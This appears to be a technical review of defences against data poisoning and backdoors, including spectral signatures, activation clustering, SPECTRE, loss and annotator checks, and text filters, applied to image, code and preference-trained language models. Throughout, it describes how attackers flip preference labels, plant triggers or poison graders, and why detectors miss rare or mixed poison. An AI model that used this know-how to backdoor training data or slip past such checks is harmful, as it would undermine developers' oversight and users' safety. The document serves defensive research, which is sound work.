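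Another test uses the silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the clusters overlap. This test was less reliable in the experiments because the scores of poisoned classes (0.09 to 0.33) overlapped with those of clean classes (0.07 to 0.11).

The most accurate test, exclusionary reclassification, requires more training. The developer trains a new classifier without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the items left out. The new classifier has never seen the false labels, so it classifies stop signs with notes as stop signs, while real speed-limit signs keep their label. The developer then divides the number of items that keep their label by the number that move to the most common other class. A result below 1 indicates poison. Across ten classes, the result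 was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

In one of these early experiments, Chen and colleagues added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them as negative, so that 10% of the negative class was poisoned. Clustering found every poisoned review without flagging a clean one. The most common words in the smaller cluster included the trigger along with "good" and "fun", which would have helped a person confirm the attack. Detection was nearly perfect on digits and traffic signs. However, poison made up 10% to 33% of the target class, and on traffic signs the backdoor did not work at 10% or less.

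Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural differences within a class would confuse the method, and it still worked. They suggest that the classifier never had to learn these differences, so its activations didn't reflect them strongly. This explanation is less reassuring for preference training, because a language model can already distinguish topics, languages and tones before that training starts, and k-means could split the data by any of these.

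### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues start in the same way but look for a single direction instead of two clusters:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data, record activations from a late layer, and group them by class.
2. Centre the activations by subtracting the class average from each item.
3. Find the direction in which the centred activations vary most. This direction, $v$, is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred item in each row.
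4. Score each item by its squared projection onto this direction, where $h_i$ is the item's activations and $\bar h$ the class average:

$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Remove the items with the highest scores and train again from scratch. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned items that the developer expects.

The algorithm can remove many clean images along with the poisoned ones. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. If the developer expects up to 250 poisoned images in an unknown class, the algorithm removes 375 images from every class. Even if it finds all 250, it also discards 3,500 clean images, which is 7% of the clean data.

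Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers such as a single coloured pixel or a small cross. In their eight main attacks with 250 poisoned images each, it removed every poisoned image in four and missed 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the trigger worked at most about one percentage point more often than in a cleanly trained network. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets.

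### Why rare poison is harder to find

Spectral signatures depend on the poison increasing the variance in some direction enough to make it the largest. An example shows how much this depends on the poison rate. Suppose that clean items have a variance of 1 along the direction that responds to the trigger. The poisoned items have the same spread but are shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations, and they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the group. The covariance formula in Tran and colleagues' proof then gives a total variance along this direction of

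$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

If the shift is 6 standard deviations and 5% of the items are poisoned, the variance rises from 1 to about 2.7. At 0.5%, it rises only to about 1.18.

Suppose that clean images also vary in brightness, with a variance of 2 in that direction. At 5% poison, the trigger's direction has the larger variance, so the algorithm picks it, and poisoned items score about 33 on average while clean ones score about 1. At 0.5%, the algorithm picks brightness instead, and both kinds of item score about 2, even though the poisoned items are as far from the clean ones as before.

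Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if the squared distance between the two averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With a variance limit of 1, the guarantee requires a shift of about 11 standard deviations at 5% poison and 35 at 0.5%. The method can also succeed with smaller shifts, as it does in the example at 5%.

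### Correcting for ordinary variation

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed in *SPECTRE* that this problem occurs in practice. They added 125 images with a single-pixel trigger to one CIFAR-10 class, and the trigger then worked 63% of the time. After the spectral-signature defence it worked 83% of the time, because the defence had removed clean images and left the poison in place. With 250 poisoned images, the defence lowered the success rate only from 89% to 88%. Tran and colleagues got much better results with the same number of images, possibly because the two papers used different triggers and classes.

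SPECTRE corrects for ordinary variation by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean items have the same variance in every direction. In the example, whitening reduces the variance in brightness from 2 to 1, so the trigger's direction now has the largest variance, at 1.18. The clean variance is hard to estimate from data that contains poison. If the developer used the ordinary variance of the whole group, whitening would reduce the variance in the trigger's direction to 1 as well.

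SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, which are designed to give good estimates when some of the data is corrupt. These methods need far more items than dimensions, so SPECTRE first projects the activations onto a smaller number of directions, chosen automatically. After whitening, it scores each item with a formula that gives more weight to the directions with the most remaining variance, without relying on only one of them.

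An experiment that left out individual steps supports this explanation. Of the 125 poisoned images, the algorithm found none without whitening, 51 when whitening used the ordinary variance, and 124 when it used the robust estimate. The algorithm also correctly identified the target class in every attack that worked more than a third of the time.

Later evidence is less favourable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that replace large ones in training. The researchers restricted the search to the target class, which should have made detection easier. SPECTRE worked on some datasets but still could not separate poisoned from clean items on CIFAR-10, and the researchers concluded it was not a reliable defence against their attack.

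SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyser, treats each item's activations as a class average plus variation that all classes share, such as that from lighting or viewing angle. It estimates the shared variation from clean data and tests whether one group or two groups fit each class better. If two fit better, the class is probably poisoned. This approach requires several classes with similar internal variation, and preference data has no obvious equivalent to these classes.

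### Comparing items with clean data

If the developer has some data known to be clean, a detector can learn what normal activations look like and flag items that differ from them. Unlike the methods above, it can test a single input, so it can also check what users send to a finished model. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(h)^2=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the clean activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how variation in one direction relates to variation in another. In one dimension, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the average.

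In the earlier example, the shift of 6 standard deviations adds 36 to the squared distance at any poison rate, because the poisoned items don't affect $\mu$ or $\Sigma$. But how easily the shift can be detected now depends on the number of dimensions. If clean activations follow a normal distribution in 10 dimensions, their squared distance averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so an extra 36 is easy to see. With the 4,096 numbers per token in Llama-2 7B, the average is 4,096 and the standard deviation about 91, so the same increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Developers would first have to reduce the number of dimensions without discarding the one that responds to the trigger.

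A trigger may also change how activations vary together without making any of them unusually large. Beatrix, the method in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), looks for such changes in image classifiers. It computes the Gram matrix $G=vv^{\top}$, where each row of $v$ contains the activations of one channel (a set of units that respond to the same feature). Each entry of $G$ measures how strongly two channels are active in the same places. Beatrix also computes versions with higher powers of the activations, which emphasise the strongest ones. It flags an input if these matrices are outliers for the class the model predicts.

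In each layer, topological evolution dynamics (TED) ranks clean reference items by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest item from the class the model predicts. A clean speed-limit sign should be close to other speed-limit signs in most layers. A stop sign with a sticky note should start near other stop signs and move towards speed-limit signs only in later layers.

All these detectors depend on having clean data that contains no poisoned examples. Hayase and colleagues excluded outlier detectors from their comparison because they did not assume that a defender has such data. Developers of chat models could ask trusted staff to label a small set of preference pairs, but if that set covered fewer topics than the full dataset, honest pairs on the missing topics could also look like outliers.

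### What these methods assume

Activation clustering and spectral signatures divide the data by class label, which concentrates the poison in the class that the attacker targets. The 250 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 experiments are about 0.5% of all the training images but almost 5% of that class. Preference pairs have no classes, and if a developer separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, each group has the same share of poison as the whole dataset. A preference dataset with 0.5% poison would then correspond to the difficult case in the variance example. The 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to backdoor a policy through PPO would correspond to the easier one, provided that the trigger caused an equally large shift.

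The poisoned items must also share a feature, usually a trigger, that moves their activations in the same direction. Hayase and colleagues tested this by adding one pixel to some of 500 poisoned images and a different pixel to the rest, then using both pixels together to trigger the backdoor. When all the images contained the same pixel, spectral signatures reduced the backdoor's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With two pixels, they reduced it only from 99% to 91%, while SPECTRE still removed the backdoor. Poison that only flips labels may have no common feature apart from the topic of the prompts.

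Latent separability does not always hold. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an early exception, in which the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and contain no visible trigger. In a class of 800 images with 100 poisoned ones, the researchers set the spectral detector to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to search.

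Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, used the silhouette score to measure how separable poisoned items were from clean ones in ten attacks on image classifiers. They calculated the score from the true division into clean and poisoned items, which a defender would not know. For BadNets, which adds a simple patch to the image, the score on CIFAR-10 was 0.51 at a poison rate of 5% and 0.36 at 0.3%. For Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct, it fell from 0.49 at 5% to −0.007 at 0.3%. The Narcissus backdoor still worked 98.9% of the time at the lower rate, so an effective attack can leave poisoned training items thoroughly mixed with clean ones.

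The Narcissus backdoor still leaves a trace in the model's activations on test images. Tajalli and colleagues also compared the activations of clean and triggered test images along the directions that best separate them. On this measure, Narcissus at 0.3% scored 1.90, close to the 2.01 of BadNets at 5%. The attack uses a stronger version of its trigger on test images than in training. A detector might therefore catch triggered inputs when someone uses the model, even if it could not find the poison in the training data.

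A low separability score can also mean that the attack failed, since a model that has not learned the trigger should not process it differently. Separability also depends on the type of network. Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks by separability and found that the rankings for two convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between one of these networks and a small vision transformer was only 0.35, partly because some attacks barely worked on the transformer. Language models are transformers, so results from convolutional networks are weak evidence of which attacks would be easy to see in language models.

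### Results on code models

Models that write text about code are closer to chat models than image classifiers are. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested the spectral method on models that summarise Python functions. The attacker used three kinds of trigger to make the model describe any function as one that safely loads from the disk: a fixed piece of code that does nothing, a "grammatical" version that varied at random, and an "adaptive" version that changed names to suit the surrounding program. Without a defence, all three worked every time, even at a poison rate of 1%.

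Le and colleagues tried 28 settings of the method, varying the number of singular vectors, the model that supplied the activations, and the share of data removed. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after removal and retraining. The first figure is for the default setting from earlier work, which uses ten singular vectors, and the second for the best setting.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
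|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

Another setting beat the default in five of the nine cases, and the best choice depended on the poison rate. At 1%, settings with ten or more singular vectors reduced the attack's success rate to 11% on average, while settings with one to three left it at 98%. This fits the variance example, because rare poison adds little variance and its direction is therefore unlikely to be among the first few. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer vectors work better at higher rates, but the evidence for this is weaker because the averages at 5% and 10% differ by less than their margins of error.

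The defence worked best when poison was rarest, partly because the attack's success depends on how much poison remains. Suppose that 10% of the data is poisoned, and the developer removes 15% of all items, including 90% of the poison. About 1.2% of the remaining data is still poisoned, and 1% was enough for the attack to work every time. In these experiments, the share of clean items in the remaining data was a much better predictor of whether the backdoor survived than recall (the share of poison removed), which was a poor one.

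Le and colleagues achieved the low success rates at 1% poison with settings that removed 10% or 15% of the data, so even a perfect ranking would have discarded 9% to 14% of the clean items. They also found that the method tended to miss longer poisoned functions when it used activations from the model CodeBERT, and shorter ones when it used activations from CodeT5. Answers in preference data also vary widely in length, which could cause similar errors.

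A defender who doesn't know the poison rate cannot easily choose the right setting. Le and colleagues suggest looking for a model that does suspiciously well on test data from the same untrusted source. At 10% poison, the model's score for similarity to the reference summaries rose from about 18 to 26 because the planted sentence is easy to predict, but at 1% the score hardly changed.

Most of these results come from small models that predate current chat models. The good results at 1% poison did not fully carry over when Le and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Even with 50 singular vectors, the fixed trigger worked every time, the grammatical one half the time, and the adaptive one in 12.5% of cases. The researchers had also chosen this setting knowing the poison rate.

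### When there is too much poison

The methods can also fail when poison is common. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, September 2026) tested both 2018 methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The attack added a small white square to images from outside the target class and relabeled them as that class. The CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five training runs, were as follows.

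| Poison rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success | Recall of clustering | Spectral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 92% | 92% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 97% | 96% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 97% | 0% | 0.545 |

At a poison rate of 10%, clustering detected no poisoned images and the spectral method did little better than guessing, although the backdoor worked almost every time. The 10% is a share of the whole training set, but the attacker put all the poisoned images into one of ten equal classes, adding 5,000 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones.

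Tamang's version of activation clustering flags a cluster only if it contains no more than 35% of its class, which prevents false alarms when k-means splits a clean class roughly in half. Where half the class was poisoned, a perfect split between poisoned and clean images would have put 50% of the class in each cluster, so the rule would have flagged neither. Tamang considers this a likely explanation for the missed poison but did not inspect the clusters. On the X-rays, where poison made up at most 28% of the target class, clustering found more than 99% of the poison on average and flagged no clean images.

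Tamang does not explain why the spectral method fails, but the formulas of Tran and colleagues suggest a reason. The average of a mixed group lies between the clean and the poisoned items, and moves towards the poisoned ones as their share increases. If poisoned items are shifted by 6 standard deviations and make up 5% of the group, clean items lie 0.3 standard deviations from the average and poisoned ones 5.7. At 50%, both lie 3 standard deviations away, on opposite sides. The method squares each item's projection, which removes the difference in sign, so the scores no longer distinguish clean items from poisoned ones.

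The fall in AUROC at lower poison rates is partly an effect of how Tamang calculated it. Tamang ranked images within each class and then compared the ranks across all classes, so the top images of a clean class ranked as high as the poisoned ones. Even perfect separation within the target class would have given an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of at most about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The measured values are fairly close to these limits at 1% and 5% but far below at 10%. On the X-rays, AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.894 as the poison rate rose, but it stayed within 0.01 of the limit, so the separation hardly got worse.

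Both methods treat the minority as suspicious, so they would flag the honest pairs if most of the data were poisoned. Attackers are unlikely to poison half of a large preference dataset. But a developer who grouped prompts by topic to make rare poison easier to find could create a group that is mostly poison, for example if the attacker had targeted a single company.

Tamang also ran the detectors on clean data. Clustering flagged no X-rays, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 3.5% of the images in one training run, 3.0% in another, and none in the remaining three. The runs differed only in their random starting point. At the two nonzero rates, clustering would falsely flag about 1,300 to 1,500 of the 42,537 preference pairs in the Anthropic dataset, compared with 212 poisoned pairs at a poison rate of 0.5%.

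## Do these defences find poisoned preference pairs?

The few published tests suggest that these defences mostly miss poisoned preference pairs. One reason is that poison can be as rare in a preference dataset as in the hardest cases above. A more basic reason is that preference pairs have no classes in which poison could stand out, and flipping a pair's label leaves its text unchanged, so a detector has to examine the text and label together.

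### What a flip does to the activations

One way to combine text and label is to subtract. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be a model's activations at the last token of the preferred and the rejected answer, and represent the pair by

$$d = h_w - h_l$$

In the vaccine example, the annotator preferred answer A, so $d$ is $h_A - h_B$. If an attacker flips the label, the result is $h_B - h_A = -d$, which has the same length as $d$ but points in the opposite direction.

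An honest annotator who preferred B would have produced the same vector, so a detector that sees only this pair cannot tell an attacker's label from a sincere minority opinion. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that human checkers cannot reliably identify flipped labels either, because a flipped label may simply express an unusual preference.

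The reversal also defeats the spectral score, which squares each item's projection onto a direction $v$. Without centring, $d$ and $-d$ would get identical scores. With centring, their scores can differ, but a high score still doesn't identify a flipped pair. Suppose the average projection is 0.6 and an honest pair has a projection of 1. Its score is $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$, and flipping the label raises this to $(-1-0.6)^2 = 2.56$. But every honest pair with a projection of −1 also scores 2.56, and these far outnumber the flipped pairs. Splitting the vectors into two clusters along this direction would at best separate typical preferences from unusual ones.

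Gradients have the same symmetry. For the simplified DPO policies that Yang and colleagues analyse, let $\Delta\psi$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, and $p$ the probability that the implicit rewards give to the original choice. The pair contributes $-\beta(1-p)\Delta\psi$ to the gradient with its original label and $+\beta p\,\Delta\psi$ with the flipped one. These point in opposite directions, and their difference is the constant shift described earlier. Yang and colleagues derive a similar shift for reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. A detector that clusters gradients would therefore also group flipped pairs with honest disagreements.

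### Flagging labels that contradict a reward model

A developer who has a reward model trained on clean data could flag every pair whose label contradicts the model's ranking. Suppose that an attacker flips 212 randomly chosen labels among the 42,537 pairs of the Anthropic dataset, a poison rate of 0.5%, and that the clean model's ranking matches 73% of the honest labels, about the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's clean 7B model. The developer would then flag 27% of the honestly labelled pairs and 73% of the flipped ones.

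| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped pairs | 155 | 57 |
| Honest pairs | 11,428 | 30,897 |

Only 1.3% of the 11,583 flagged pairs are poisoned, compared with 0.5% of the whole dataset. Discarding them all would lower the poison rate to about 0.2%, but would also remove more than a quarter of the honest data. The discarded pairs would include most of those in which annotators held minority views, so the remaining data would represent people's preferences less well.

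A stricter threshold helps somewhat. If the score differences of honest pairs are normally distributed with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 1, 73% of them are positive, and those of flipped pairs have a mean of −0.61. Flagging only the strongest contradictions, at a false positive rate of 1%, then catches about 29 of the 212 flips along with 423 honest pairs. Precision, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned, rises to about 6%, but 86% of the poisoned pairs remain.

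Under the same assumptions, an unsupervised search would have difficulty finding the flipped pairs. They are shifted by only 1.2 standard deviations, and at a poison rate of 0.5% they raise the variance in this direction by less than 1%. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires a shift of about 35 standard deviations at that rate.

Real data can be less favourable than this model. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports a test of detectors on poisoned preference pairs for reward models that judge generated images. One detector scored each pair by how far the rejected image's reward exceeded the preferred image's. Its AUROC was 0.670, but at a false positive rate of 5% it caught only 4.5% of the poisoned pairs, slightly fewer than random flagging would. Another looked for preferred images with low rewards. It had an AUROC of 0.657 and caught 8.6% at the same false positive rate. Poisoned pairs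 tended to look more suspicious than clean ones, but few were among the most suspicious pairs, which a developer would discard first.

### Why a shared trigger makes detection easier

A trigger gives the poisoned pairs something in common besides their reversed labels. Suppose the attacker in the example adds the same word to all 212 prompts, and no other prompt contains it. A developer who counted disagreements separately for each word would find 155 among these 212 pairs, while honest labels would produce about 57. The excess is about 15 times the standard deviation expected by chance, so it would stand out even in a search through every word in the dataset.

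Without a trigger, the developer can only count disagreements in the whole dataset. The flips raise the total from about 11,485 to 11,583, an increase of roughly one standard deviation. To notice even that, the developer would have to know the disagreement rate in unpoisoned data to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

Activations could extend this search to triggers that are harder to count, such as a rephrased sentence or a writing style. Subtracting one answer's activations from the other's could remove part of the signal, because both answers share a prompt and the trigger may affect them similarly. A detector should therefore also examine the prompt's activations or the sum of the two answers' activations, neither of which depends on the label. This makes triggered pairs easier to find in principle, but the developer still needs a method that distinguishes the trigger from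 all the other differences between prompts.

### Tests on flipped labels without a trigger

Wu and colleagues tested four defences against an attacker who can only flip labels. The attacker wants a reward model to score one chosen outcome above others (promotion) or below them (demotion). In the language-model experiment, the outcomes were answers in a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs, and the reward model started from LLaMA-7B. To promote an answer, the attacker finds the pairs in which the losing answer most resembles it and flips their labels so that those answers win. The attacker can measure similarity by how close two answers are in a model's activations or in their scores from a clean reward model.

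Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely fell. Wu and colleagues had chosen the hardest targets, promoting the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest. They attribute the high success rate to the dataset, which has a limited range of prompts and many identical or similar answers, so a few flips can change how the reward model scores a whole group of answers.

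The attack also affected the policy. Wu and colleagues picked a target answer at random. After clean training, the policy chose that answer less than 1% of the time. After RLHF with 1% of the labels flipped, it did so 93% of the time, and with 5% flipped, 99%. Rando and Tramèr needed a 5% poisoning rate with PPO, but they were trying to make a model harmful on every topic, which is a far broader goal than promoting one answer.

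The four defences work in different ways:

- **Spectral outliers** removes the pairs with the highest spectral scores before training.
- **Loss outliers** trains a reward model, removes the pairs with the highest loss (1.5 times as many as the attacker flipped), and trains again.
- **Meta-Sift** searches for a subset of the data that is likely to be clean.
- **ALIBI** adds random noise to the labels, which limits the influence of any single one, and then uses Bayesian inference to correct for the noise.

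Wu and colleagues ran these defences in four settings. They left Meta-Sift out of the language-model test because it requires repeated training, and it gave no consistent protection elsewhere. The table shows the other three.

| Setting | Spectral outliers | Loss outliers | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 0.3% of labels flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
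| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Considerable effect in two of three tasks |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Usually similar to ALIBI | Limited effect, but the most consistent |
| Product recommendations | Little effect | Little effect | At 10% flipped, success falls from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

The language-model result is weaker evidence against internal inspection than it first appears, because the spectral test used embeddings of the input text rather than the hidden layers of a reward model trained on the poisoned data. Wu and colleagues put the preferred answer first in each pair and joined the two embeddings end to end, so flipping a label only swapped the two halves. The embeddings could not reflect anything the reward model had learned from the false labels, and spectral signatures are meant to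 find that learned difference. Each language-model experiment was also run only once, compared with five times in the other settings.

The loss test's failure is more informative. Set to remove 1.5 times as many pairs as were flipped, the test would have removed about 135. If honest labels contradict the reward model as often here as in the Anthropic data, thousands of honest pairs also have high loss, and the test could remove those instead of the poisoned ones. The attack may also lower the loss of the poisoned pairs. When an attacker flips most of the labels on a group of similar answers, the reward model can learn the false preference, and the remaining honest labels in that group then have the higher loss.

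### Tests on triggered pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested detectors that do use a trained model's internals, in a setting that should have been easier. They poisoned 5% of the Anthropic dataset by adding the same trigger to each chosen pair and swapping its labels, trained the policy with DPO, and confirmed that the backdoor worked. They then tried three ways of finding the poisoned pairs.

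The spectral test examined each of the last two layers of Mistral 7B separately. It flagged the 10% of items that correlated most strongly with the direction of greatest variation. The poisoned items did not separate from the clean ones, and the filter failed to remove them.

The second test clustered the gradients of the last layer, because earlier work on images had found that effective poison forms small, isolated groups early in training. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried five and ten clusters on a Llama 7B model at several points in training. The only clusters that were mostly poison had one to five items, so removing them would have left almost all of the roughly 2,100 poisoned pairs in the data.

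The third test filtered pairs by their loss. Removing the 10% with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the attacker had chosen pairs at random or selected influential ones. Removing pairs with low loss caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had selected pairs using DPO scores from a clean model, but missed most of it when the attacker had chosen pairs at random or by their gradients. A trigger makes the attacker's label easy to predict, so a model that has learned the backdoor may fit poisoned pairs unusually well.

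Catching 60% of the poisoned pairs would probably not have stopped the attack. If the low-loss filter also removed 10% of the data, about 30% of what it removed was poisoned, and so was 2.2% of what remained. In the Llama 2 experiments, a poison rate of 0.5% was enough when the attacker selected pairs in this way.

The conference version of *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) concludes that existing anomaly detectors from image research were not sufficient. This is fair for the versions tested, but the spectral test was basic. It used a single direction, and the work on code models suggests that one direction is often too few. Unlike SPECTRE, it also did not correct for ordinary variation. Language-model activations vary with topic, length and tone, and this variation could easily have exceeded the trigger's effect. *SAFER* (2025) takes a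 more targeted approach and cleans preference data using interpretable features from inside a reward model.

### Checking the annotators

If a developer cannot tell from a single pair whether its label is honest, they can look at all the labels from one person. Suppose that 40 annotators each label an equal share of the Anthropic dataset, about 1,063 pairs, and that one of them produces all 212 flipped labels. A clean reward model would disagree with that annotator about 385 times, compared with 287 times for an average colleague. The difference is almost seven standard deviations, but it would stand out less because honest annotators also differ in their standards.

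As a different precaution, Wu and colleagues recommend collecting data from many annotators who each label only a small part of it. The safety dataset they used comes from a collection of about 330,000 question–answer pairs labelled by only 70 people, so four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. If 1,000 annotators labelled equal shares, an attacker would need about 50 accounts to poison 5%, but only three to poison 0.3%, which was enough to promote a single answer.

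Such limits also make malicious annotators harder to identify individually. If ten of the 40 annotators in the example split the 212 flips evenly, each would have only about ten extra disagreements, which is less than one standard deviation. A developer would then have to notice that several accounts disagree with the others on the same kinds of pair.

Wu and colleagues also recommend having several people label each pair and taking the majority vote. Suppose that four of the 70 annotators are malicious and that three of the 70, chosen at random, judge each pair. At least two of the three would be malicious on about 0.7% of pairs. Exactly one would be malicious on another 15.7%, and that person's vote would decide the outcome whenever the two honest annotators disagreed. If the honest annotators disagree 27% of the time, the attackers would decide about 5% of pairs in total, only slightly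 fewer than the 5.7% they would decide without voting.

With majority voting, nearly all the pairs that malicious annotators decide are ones on which honest annotators are divided. Voting therefore gives good protection against labels that mark a plainly harmful answer as better, but does less to stop a group that wants to tilt answers on a contested subject. The votes also record who is repeatedly in the minority, but three votes per pair cost three times as much as one.

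Developers can also restrict who may write or edit prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues stress the integrity of prompts because their attack had to poison at least 25% of the data when they could only flip labels. Restricting access to prompts would not have stopped the attack of Wu and colleagues, in which the attacker did not write or edit any prompts.

### Screening and rewriting the text

Other defences inspect the words instead of the labels or activations. In *Insider Training*, a 2025 study from the LASR Labs research programme, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested such filters on an attack that uses a poisoned grader. During reinforcement learning, one grader rewarded the model for short answers while another secretly rewarded praise for a target, either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The attacker also replaced a quarter or half of the 500 training prompts with ones that invited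 the model to mention the target.

The filters examined only the prompts. One used a language model as a judge, another looked for words that were more common than in clean data, and a semantic filter looked for prompts that were more similar to each other than to clean ones. The table gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Filter | Turkeys, 25% poison | UK, 25% poison | UK, 50% poison from existing prompts |
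|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| Random removal, for comparison | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |

The best filter caught 68% of the prompts about turkeys but only 6% of the comparable ones about the United Kingdom. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the clean prompts and the United Kingdom in 2.2%, so a cluster of prompts about turkeys is more unusual. In the attacks that favoured the United Kingdom, filtering weakened the model's new preference no more reliably than removing prompts at random. The filters also had no access to the rewards, which the attack mainly relied on.

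False alarms may be a greater problem on safety data. Draganov and colleagues ran two of the filters on an unpoisoned collection of harmful prompts that developers use to teach models to refuse. They had set the filters to flag 10% of unpoisoned items, but the semantic filter flagged 13.6% of this collection and the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6%. Preference data about harmlessness also contains many harmful prompts, so a filter calibrated on ordinary instructions could discard much of it.

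Rewriting every training example avoids the need to decide which ones are poisoned. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite each example before supervised fine-tuning, using similar examples from a collection assumed to be benign. Across five backdoor attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this lowered the attacks' average success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, compared with 41.0% for simple paraphrasing. In one timing test, rewriting with benign examples increased the total running time by 38.5%.

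Paraphrasing was much less effective against poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt mixed 2% malicious examples into a set of 5,000, after which Llama-3.1 8B complied with 72.0% of harmful requests, up from 2.1%. With paraphrased data the rate was 73.3%, but rewriting the data with benign examples reduced the rate to 33.4%.

These results do not transfer directly to preference pairs. Rewriting a prompt could remove an odd word or fixed sentence, but a trigger that is part of the request, such as a company's name, would probably remain. Rewriting cannot correct a flipped label. It could also damage the data by turning a harmful rejected answer into a harmless one, because the label would then apply to a comparison that no annotator had made. A developer could rewrite only the prompts, but this might also change which answer people prefer.

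### Why judging items separately can mislead

Most of these filters assume that a poisoned item is harmful in itself. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with almost no effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. They instructed a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user named Michael. A filter kept only lists of integers, so the data contained no German. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German.

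Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. The new student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Longer training on the poison alone had no effect, and 20 times as much poison without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers.

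They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name always appears together with the task of continuing numbers, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly attributes German to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor, as a share of the original trait, is

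$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 that Clarke and colleagues chose, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated, the strength stays at 3%.

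The effect also appeared when Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. When all the training examples showed cheating, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% did and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%.

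A developer who buys data from several suppliers might train a small model on each batch and approve the batch if the model behaves well. The German lists would have passed this test, and a reader who checked them one by one would have approved them too. It is safer to test a model trained on the full mixture, although the tester still has to use the trigger to see the backdoor. The 2018 activation methods already train on the whole dataset. If a developer ran them on separate batches to save computing time, the backdoor might not form, and there would be no trace of it to detect.

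Filters can also fail when poisoned data is mixed with clean data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning mixture of poisoned and clean examples that made models more favourable towards Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Even the strongest filters had little effect. The attack did not work for every combination of subjects, and it failed when Catholicism was the trigger and Reagan was the target.

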